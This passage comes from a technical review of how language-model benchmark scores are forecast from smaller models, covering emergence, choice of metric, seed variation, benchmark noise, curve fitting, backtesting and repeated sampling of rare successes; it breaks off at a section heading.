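| Raw probability of the right option | 2% | 4% |
| Raw probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 1%, 1% | 5%, 2%, 1% |
| Right option after rescaling | 40% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller one does, but it does worse on every later measure because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more. Such cases aren't unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the raw probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with compute, and that for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

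For each question in twelve benchmarks, they computed how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in each of five families. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right option's raw probability. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one across the listed options cut that share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The same order held in at least 82% of their comparisons across benchmarks and families.

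Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1. Even if a question goes from wrong to right once and stays there, its correlation with scale across evenly spaced models exceeds 0.75 only when the switch falls in the middle half of the range. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because both of those measures are continuous. Using the Brier score doesn't prevent that fall either, since it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options.

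In three of the five families, the data come from only one or two model sizes at different points in training, so "compute" there mostly means progress through a run. The result still gives reason to be cautious about forecasts for individual questions. Schaeffer and colleagues think the problem extends to whole benchmarks, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can flip an answer, and these flips don't just cancel out. That may be too pessimistic for models from a single developer. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 on ARC Challenge was close, so a benchmark average can be much easier to predict than results on its individual questions.

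One suggestion is to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, though it is unclear whether anyone can do this accurately. The raw probability of the right option is the most predictable measure, but it is also the least closely tied to whether the model chooses that option.

### Skills that stay at the floor on continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a model that finds every option more plausible than before hasn't learned to tell them apart. They cite *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), in which Xia and colleagues saw wrong options become more probable during pretraining along with the right ones, with the two diverging only at the end. A smooth curve for the right option alone doesn't show when they diverge.

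Du and colleagues also object to how people read the Brier score. On a four-option test where the right answer is equally often A, B, C and D, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average. One that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is chance performance. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less confident. Du and colleagues suspect that this explains the smooth LaMDA curves. They guess that the 2023 paper divided its scores by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model beats chance on the four tasks the paper plots.

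"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plots test scores against pretraining loss. It covers models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. At the same loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores. On eight datasets, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models scored at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

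They then trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. None scored far from chance on the four hard datasets. The largest run used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so this result agrees with the 2022 plot, where models were still at chance on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP.

For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. Both stayed no better than chance above a loss of about 2.2 and improved below it. On these two exams, then, switching to a continuous measure didn't remove the floor. (They did not do this for GSM8K, which they scored only by exact match, so pⁿ could still explain its flat stretch.)

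The experiment supports a late start rather than a sudden jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could be right that abrupt rises are often a product of the metric, while Du and colleagues are right that some skills can't be detected until the loss is low enough. The late start is the bigger problem for forecasting, because a gradual rise doesn't help someone who has only models from before it begins.

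MMLU tests knowledge, but a model also has to know how to answer with one of the listed letters, and that may be what models learn at a loss of 2.2. If so, the threshold is weak evidence of when they learned the law or history being tested. The number also can't be reused for other developers' models. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the text it is measured on, so another model with a loss of 2.2 may be on either side of the threshold.

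### The same model trained with many seeds

All these curves treat a model of a given size as either having a skill or lacking it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models hundreds of times with different random seeds and often found that some runs learned a skill while others didn't.

In their main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained each model size with 200 random seeds, making the networks wider in one series and deeper in the other. The smallest models all failed on the longer sums. Once the networks reached three layers in the depth series, or two attention heads per layer in the width series, the runs split into one group that mostly failed and another that did well. Larger models had more runs in the better group.

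The most common score jumped at a certain model size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues think that change marks the smallest model that can learn the skill at all. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so someone with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

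The average over runs is

$$\bar S = (1-s)\,S_0 + s\,S_1$$

where s is the share of runs that learn the skill, S₁ is their average score and S₀ is the average score of the rest. Take a made-up skill on which successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%:

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
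| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, at a size determined by chance, and a 41% chance of seeing the scores rise and then fall at least once. Averaging three runs per size helps only a little, because the average can take only four values, 30 points apart. Averaging many runs gives a smooth curve, but the average at the middle size is 45%, which no individual model scores. However, if the share of successful runs rises steeply with size, even an average over hundreds of runs will show a jump.

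The average across runs can also fall while the successful runs improve on average. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, widening the network lowered the overall average over part of the range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded. Among runs with over 50% accuracy, the average kept rising.

To check whether exact match was creating the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, and still found both groups. This is the most direct evidence against the view that continuous measures always smooth out a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also counts these split distributions among the discontinuities that remain when researchers change the metric.

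A second experiment trained models to turn sentences into questions. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule is to move the main verb's "can" to the front. A model that has only learned to move the first "can" or "can't" picks "can't" instead. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the other scores 0%. Of 80 six-layer models trained from different seeds, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The three-layer models clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

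Training a large language model 80 times isn't feasible, so for MMLU the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%, which is below chance, because they didn't produce a valid option. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group near 0% at the 10% mixture. The loss on the answers also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but the ordinary training loss had only one peak.

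The MMLU result mostly reflects partly reset models learning to answer in the right format. It makes the format explanation of Du and colleagues' threshold more plausible, but it doesn't show that fully pretrained models split the same way on knowledge or reasoning. *PolyPythias* doesn't help, because all its runs were at chance on the harder benchmarks. Nobody has trained enough seeds of a large model to settle this. If large models do split, a forecast for a single model would need to give its probability of success and its score if it succeeds, neither of which the usual sigmoid provides.

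### Checking a benchmark for signal and noise

Before reading anything into a rise or a dip, a researcher should know how much the benchmark moves by itself. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a cheap check. Take several models trained with similar compute, for example on different text, and compare the spread of their scores with the wobble of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints:

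$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{mean score}}$$

A benchmark is useful if the differences between models' scores are large compared with the noise in those scores. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, has low noise, but the models' scores are close together. On ARC Challenge the models are further apart, but the scores are noisy. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range.

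Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on models trained on 25 different collections of text. They measured how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same two collections. The ratio predicted this agreement, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. In a separate test on 30 tasks, they fitted curves on small models to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the 13B model's score was noisier (a correlation of 0.65). When a forecast's error is smaller than the noise in the target model's score, its accuracy is partly luck.

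The gap between the highest and lowest of 25 scores is large even when the models are equally good. If the models scatter as much as one model's checkpoints do, the expected ratio is about 3.9 from noise alone, so a ratio of 4 with 25 models isn't evidence that the benchmark can tell them apart. With five models, the expected ratio is 2.3.

An emergence curve should be read by comparing models of neighbouring sizes. A range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints implies a standard deviation of about 0.4, so two sizes would have to differ by roughly 1.2 points before the gap is clearly more than checkpoint noise. Noise alone could explain a smaller dip.

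Checkpoint noise is a reasonable proxy for ordinary variation between seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in half of them and the order of the data in the other half, and both kinds of variation closely tracked the noise over the last checkpoints. But checkpoint noise would miss the splits between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found, because a run that never learned to add long numbers will fail at them in each of its last checkpoints and so look stable.

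### What to report

Researchers should report the score that users care about. For a sum or a piece of code, that is usually whether the whole answer is right. Exact match measures this, while a smoother score measures something else. Someone who needs a correct invoice gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten, so a jump in exact match matters to them even if accuracy on each token improved smoothly.

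A continuous measure should accompany the score, to show whether anything was improving before the score moved. For open answers, this can be the loss on the correct answer or the edit distance from it. Edit distance needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a developer doesn't reveal probabilities. Averages over tokens should be reported with the result for the worst token, where a missing skill such as carrying in arithmetic would show up. For multiple choice, the natural measure is the right option's probability, rescaled to the listed options, with the chance level marked on the plot. Heineman and colleagues recommend loss-based measures over accuracy because they have a better signal-to-noise ratio. That helps with precision, but the loss on the right option alone can't show whether the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong ones.

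It also helps to give the number of test questions, count invalid answers separately from wrong ones, and plot each seed as a point. If the seeds form two groups, the analysis should fit one curve to the share of successful runs and another to their scores.

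## Fitting the curve and testing it on larger models of the same family

Researchers fit a curve to the small models' scores and extend it to larger models, mostly in one of two ways. A direct fit predicts accuracy from training compute. A two-step fit predicts a loss from compute, then predicts accuracy from that loss.

### Fitting accuracy straight to compute

The sigmoid from the first section turns into a straight line after a change of variable. With S for the score, f for the floor and c for the ceiling,

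$$\ln\frac{S-f}{c-S} = k(x-m)$$

where x is again the base-10 logarithm of training compute, k the slope and m the midpoint. Statisticians call the left-hand side a logit. The researcher converts each model's score to a logit, fits a straight line against x, extends the line to the target's compute, and converts the result back into a score.

Suppose the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. If a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 10% and one trained with 10²² scores 30%, their logits are −2.20 and −0.85, so the line rises by 1.35 for every tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 0.50 at 10²³ FLOP, a score of 62%, and 1.85 at 10²⁴, a score of 86%.

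A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no hint of how wrong the forecast might be. Changing the readings slightly does:

| Score at 10²¹ FLOP | Score at 10²² FLOP | Forecast at 10²³ | Forecast at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| 8% | 30% | 68% | 91% |
| 12% | 30% | 57% | 81% |
| 8% | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

On a test of 200 questions, the standard error is about 2 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, so chance could easily produce any of these scores. Sampling error alone gives the forecast at 10²³ FLOP a 95% interval of 44% to 78%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to 54% to 70%.

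The predictions also depend on the assumed ceiling. If the true ceiling is 80%, the curve fitted to the original readings predicts 57% at 10²³ FLOP and 73% at 10²⁴. A researcher can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from models that score 10% and 30%, and so has to estimate it another way, for instance by checking how many of the benchmark's official answers are wrong.

Very low scores can distort the fit. Going from 1% to 2% changes the logit by 0.70, as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a couple of lucky guesses can change the slope of the fitted line. To avoid this, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) excludes every run that scores less than 5 points above chance. This removes a lot of noise but introduces a small bias, because it keeps some weak models only because they guessed luckily.

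Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, also use a different curve:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the accuracy and C the training compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, leaving only A and α to fit. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is also S-shaped but lopsided. It is steepest where Q is 37%, and it approaches 1 more slowly than it rises from 0.

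This curve passes through the same scores of 10% and 30%, but it gives 53% at 10²³ FLOP and 72% at 10²⁴, where the logistic curve gave 62% and 86%. Because both curves fit the data exactly, the choice between them has to rest on something other than the small models' scores. Here that choice changes the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP by 14 points.

### Going through the loss

The two-step fit takes advantage of the fact that loss is easier to predict than accuracy. In the recipe of Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, the loss in question is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. The first step fits a law of the Hoffmann form, in parameters and tokens, to that loss. The second step fits a sigmoid from the loss to accuracy:

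$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. To forecast the target model's accuracy, the researcher puts its parameter count and number of training tokens into the loss law, then puts the predicted loss into the sigmoid.

The first step of this two-step method can use small models that still answer at chance, since their loss is already falling. The second step can also use models from outside the ladder, as Meta did with Llama 2 when forecasting Llama 3. But the method needs a loss that tracks performance on the task, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use when a task requires working code or an exact answer.

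The second step multiplies any error in the predicted loss by the slope of the sigmoid at that point. On a four-option test with a = 0.75 and k = −8, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by 3 points at the midpoint, but by only about 1 point once accuracy has covered nine tenths of its rise. A two-step forecast is therefore most sensitive to these errors where the capability is emerging, which is usually where people want a forecast.

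The second step adds its own error, because the target's loss is normally lower than any loss in the fit, so the sigmoid must be extrapolated too. If the two errors are typically 3 and 2 points and independent, the total is typically 3.6 points. If they have the same sign, the total is 5. They can also cancel, making a forecast look good even though neither step was accurate. Bhagia and colleagues therefore report the error of each step as well as that of the whole chain.

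### How far off the forecasts were

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested a two-step fit on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained these on three public collections of web text, after trying 435 small configurations to find good settings. Their first step predicts the loss on ordinary text from compute and the number of tokens per parameter. The second converts the loss into the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks:

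$$\text{error} = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The curve was fitted on six small models per training dataset, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used to predict the performance of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute to train as all six together. On the RedPajama dataset, the predicted average error rate differed from the actual rate by 0.05% of its value. That accuracy is almost certainly partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.94% on another dataset and by 3.6% for a RedPajama model with 1.4 billion parameters and a very long training run.

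The forecasts for single tasks were much worse. For HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, the predicted error rate was off by 26%, 80% and 82% on the three collections. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, an 82% miss is about 25 percentage points. Averaging over 17 tasks lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which is fine for comparing two ways of training a model but little help in predicting whether the next model will have one particular skill.

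Gadre and colleagues also left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, and the prediction error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounts for nearly nine tenths of the compute in the fit, and leaving it out widens the compute gap between the largest fitted model and the target from about 24-fold to about 280-fold. Their forecast of the loss never used that model and was within 0.7%. Forecasts of accuracy need larger models in the fit, and more compute, than forecasts of loss.

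Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated further, using a ladder of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of two OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores for both models. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B, so the forecasts for the other four tasks must have been off by more than 5 points on average. Scores on those four tasks generally also fluctuated a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, the same pattern that Heineman and colleagues found.

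Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less far and got smaller errors. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and for the main test kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted their two-parameter law on runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of easy science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

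They also ran the two-step method on their own models. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the formula for the second step, against 1.5 for the direct law in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to errors building up across the steps. That may be part of it, but on average the two-step curves also fitted the small models less well than the direct law did, so they were already worse before any extrapolation.

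Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points. The two tests differ a great deal, so the results may not conflict. The OLMo targets took around 100 times the compute of the entire ladder, and the number of tokens per parameter varied. Krajewski and colleagues fixed that ratio and extrapolated less than one order of magnitude beyond their data, starting from models whose accuracy was already well above the floor. A direct fit is probably better for a short extrapolation when accuracy is already rising, while for a long one it's safer to predict loss first and then accuracy from it. Neither paper settles which method is better in general.

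### Why another study found that most tasks are unpredictable

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the models of Gadre and colleagues across all 46 tasks in the original evaluation. Scores improved smoothly enough to predict from the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

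This result mostly doesn't contradict the claim in the title of Gadre and colleagues' paper that models scale reliably, because they tested forecasts only on a selected group of tasks, and this result concerns how large such a group is. They kept 17 of the 46 tasks, or 37%, by requiring that at least one of their models with 154 million parameters score 10 points or more above chance. The 17 and the 18 needn't be the same tasks, but both papers are compatible with the view that performance on a bit over a third of common benchmarks can be forecast well at this scale.

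Lourie and colleagues call a task predictable only if its scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classify tasks where scores stay flat and then rise in an S-curve as sudden takeoffs, because such a curve is hard to extend from its early part. Every textbook emergence curve therefore counts as unpredictable. This standard is fair if the small models are all on the flat part of the curve, but too strict if several of them have already started to climb.

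Lourie and colleagues' other findings are harder to explain away. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared to improve sooner, although the CoQA scores had not changed.

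They also compared two sets of models from different research groups on ten tasks that both groups had used. On Commonsense QA, scores went up and down with scale in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The groups had built their models differently, and one had given fewer answer options per question. This suggests that a curve fitted on one version of a test can't be applied to another version with the same name. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend, but only because its losses covered too narrow a range. The set with a wider range did show a trend, so the models used to fit a curve need to cover a wide range of losses.

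Poor tuning may account for some of the 28 irregular tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which two of the same authors published a year later, found that even the law for loss disappears when the small models have poor settings. Gadre and colleagues searched carefully for good settings at 20 tokens per parameter, but didn't search again for other ratios or other training text. Lourie and colleagues allow that better tuning might make some of the tasks regular, and describe their result as a finding about current practice.

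### More parameters in the formula

When a curve misses, it's tempting to add a term to it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, show what can happen. They took the five smallest Pythia models in the original suite, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and fitted formulas of increasing complexity to their loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They then predicted the loss of the three larger models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The errors below are average percentages of the loss, and the last column is for the second Pythia suite, trained on text without near-duplicates:

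| Numbers to fit | Error on the five small models | Error on the three large models | Same, second suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The formula with two fitted constants is a plain power law, A/N^α. It has no term for the loss that remains however large the model gets, so its forecast for the 12B model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding that term as a third constant removes most of the error. With five constants, the formula fits the small models even better, but its forecast becomes much less accurate.

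This happens because the extra terms look nearly identical over such a short range of sizes. Several very different combinations of them match the five small models about equally well, so tiny amounts of noise determine which one the fit produces. Zhao and Ren measure this with the condition number, which is roughly how much a fit can magnify small errors in the data. It is 32 for the formula with three numbers and almost 98,000 for the one with five. Researchers can calculate it without the large models, so they can use it as an advance warning.

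This test covers only loss on one family, and the two suites share most of their training text, so they're hardly independent. But the same pattern appears with accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-parameter law with a six-parameter curve that allows a bend in the middle. The six-parameter curve fitted the small models more closely but did slightly worse on the large ones, with an average error of 2.5 points instead of 2.0. It was still more accurate than the two-parameter law on six of the twelve benchmarks.

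It is better to fit only the parameters that the small models can determine than to use as few as possible, since the two-number formula for Pythia also failed badly. For an emergence curve, that usually means setting the floor from the chance level and the ceiling from an audit of the test's answers, and fitting only the midpoint and the slope. If nobody has audited the test, the honest option is to repeat the forecast with several plausible ceilings.

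### Learning the shape from other training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, to predict how a language model's accuracy will develop, instead of choosing a formula for the curve. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the language model's accuracy over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and returns a range of likely accuracies for any later point in the run.

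The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from loss. The logistic curve had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss, which the network did not receive.

The network had a large advantage, however, because it saw the early accuracies of the run it was predicting, while the logistic curve was the same for every run. Hu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible model on those accuracies and only 10% from the token probabilities. The network therefore forecasts the rest of a run from its first fifth, and is of little use for a model that nobody has begun to train. It also covers only multiple-choice-style tasks.

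The network is still useful for deciding whether to continue a run. Given the start of two runs, it correctly predicted which would have the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. It also gives a range instead of a single number, and the range is about as wide as it should be, since the one meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6% of them.

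### Holding models out and stating the error

A good fit on the small models is weak evidence that the curve will accurately forecast larger ones. The forecast can only be properly tested on a larger model that was left out of the fit. Holding out a random model from the middle of the size range tests whether the curve can interpolate, which is much easier than extrapolating.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, use a systematic version of this test called backtesting. They predict how Pythia 12B performs on 128 problems from GSM8K. They fit a curve using only models and checkpoints trained with very little compute, measure its error on the 12B model, add models and checkpoints trained with somewhat more compute, and repeat. When they fitted the success rate on a single attempt against compute, forecasts became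 reliable only once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Before that, both the forecasts and the fitted coefficients varied a lot. Splitting compute into parameters and tokens gave a tighter fit over the whole range but hardly improved predictions for the 12B model.

Even the reliable forecasts are approximate, because their error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a model that solves 2% of the problems, the forecast could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3%.

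They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution. The coefficients of that curve barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The forecasts were no better overall, though, so stable coefficients are a good sign but don't replace checking the forecast. The curve also takes the target's own probability as an input, so before the target is trained, it can only be the second step of a two-step fit.

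The backtest should cover as large a jump in compute as the real forecast. Someone with models of up to 10²² FLOP who wants to predict one at 10²⁴ should first refit the curve on models of up to 10²⁰ and see how well it predicts the ones at 10²². If all the models below 10²⁰ are at the floor, this test is impossible, and the forecaster should say clearly that nobody has checked a jump of that length.

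The reported error shouldn't come from the same model used to choose the formula. Anyone who tries five formulas and reports only the smallest error will understate the real one. In the Pythia example, three numbers gave the best result on the first suite, with an error of 5.9%. The 10.2% error on the second suite is a fairer estimate of how well that choice works, but it is still optimistic because the suites are so similar.

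Researchers should also list every task they tried, including those they dropped for being too close to chance, and report the error for each task. Without the dropped tasks, a reader can't tell whether a method works on most benchmarks or only a third of them.

The error interval has to cover more than the scatter around the curve. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to varying numbers of tokens per parameter, and its average error was 0.9 points on the runs used to fit it and 1.8 on the held-out ones. For a version covering repeated attempts at coding problems, the errors were 1.1 and 2.8. An interval based on how well the curve fits the small models would have been at most about half as wide as needed. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they don't provide calibrated intervals.

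A reasonable procedure is to resample the test questions and training seeds, refit the curve each time, and repeat this with every formula that fits about equally well. In the example with readings of 10% and 30% on 200 questions, the logistic curve gives a 95% interval of 44% to 78% at 10²³ FLOP, and the lopsided curve gives 39% to 65%. Since there is no reason to prefer either curve, the reported interval should be 39% to 78%. This still leaves out differences between seeds and any doubt about the ceiling. If backtests over the same distance missed by more than this, the interval should be wider.

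## Forecasting a skill on which the small models score near zero

The fits in the previous section work best when the small models already score well above the floor, but they often don't on the skills people most want to forecast. Researchers have tried four ways around this: measuring tiny success rates more precisely, finetuning the small models on the task, taking part of the curve from other models, and making the test easier.

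### How two lucky answers change the forecast

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 1% on an open-answer test of 200 questions, and one trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 2%. A logistic fit with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% forecasts a score of about 14% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second model gets six answers right instead of four, its score is 3% and the forecast rises to about 47%. If the first model also gets one answer right instead of two, the forecast rises to 88%. If the first model gets none right, the formula gives no forecast, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

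Even on a longer test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives the 14% forecast a 95% interval from about 1% to 69%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen2.5 on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored about 12%.

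Much of that error probably came from measuring the small models' success rates with too few answers. The forecasts used ten answers to each of 60 problems, and at its true success rate the 0.5B model would get only about one of those 600 right. For a separate experiment, the team sampled both small models over 4,000 times per problem and measured success rates of 0.175% and 0.665%. A sigmoid through those two figures predicts about 20% for the 32B model, which is still too high but much closer.

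### Sampling until the model succeeds

Taking more samples is the idea behind PassUntil, a method from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, the model keeps generating random answers until r of them are right. Its score on that question is

$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

where K is the number of answers it took. In practice r is 1 or 2, and the model stops after about 100,000 answers if it hasn't succeeded. A model that solves a question once in 10,000 tries now scores about 0.0001 instead of zero. Unlike edit distance or the loss on the right answer, this is still a measure of how often the whole answer is right.

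The formula is the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate, but with so few successes it is too high on average. If r is 1 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 0.7%, seven times the true rate. With r = 2, it is about twice the true rate. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased but needs at least two successes. The bias is worst at low success rates, so it inflates the estimates for the weakest models most and makes the curve look flatter than it is.

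Hu and colleagues then fit

$$\ln(-\ln \text{PU}) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

which is the lopsided curve from the previous section with parameters in place of compute. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text, at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the curve on the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the largest one.

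They fitted the curve in two ways. The first used the average success rate over the whole test. The second fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the predictions, because success rates on easy questions level off while those on hard ones have barely started to improve. For questions that the small models never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the reference answer.

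| Test and model series | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the best of the four results, in the first row, where the question-by-question forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual score. On Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from a string of emoji, the same method was off by 19%, more than the simpler fit.

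Even a 19% error is small compared with the errors in the made-up example, so careful sampling helps. But the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the compute, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. These results don't show that the method can predict a score on the steep part of the curve, and Hu and colleagues haven't tried it on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

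Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a model with a success rate of p needs about 1/p answers for each success. Suppose a test has 200 questions, answers are 200 tokens long, and the smallest model reaches the sampling limit on every question. Generating the answers would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, over twice the compute used to train that model.

The method also needs a test on which guessing scores about zero. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random gets every question right after about four tries. Even for Emoji Movie, the team removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because models could guess them by chance.

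More sampling doesn't fix the forecast when the curve changes shape. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to follow an unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster with size than the law predicts, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left gaps in the curve. Each task had only 20 questions, so the result is tentative.

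Hu and colleagues prove that having many steps in a task doesn't cause this acceleration if success on each step follows the law. Success on the whole chain then slows down relative to the law, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a model has several internal mechanisms for a task and that its success rate follows the best one. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly can then overtake the others. A curve based on this idea fitted the data better, but this is weak evidence because the curve has four numbers to fit instead of two. If they're right, a forecaster could measure every small model perfectly and still miss a mechanism that takes over at a larger size.

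A variant that takes less compute gives each model a fixed number of attempts, k, and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* reports that the choice of k changes the coefficients of the fitted law and how well it extrapolates.

### Finetuning on the task, then extrapolating back

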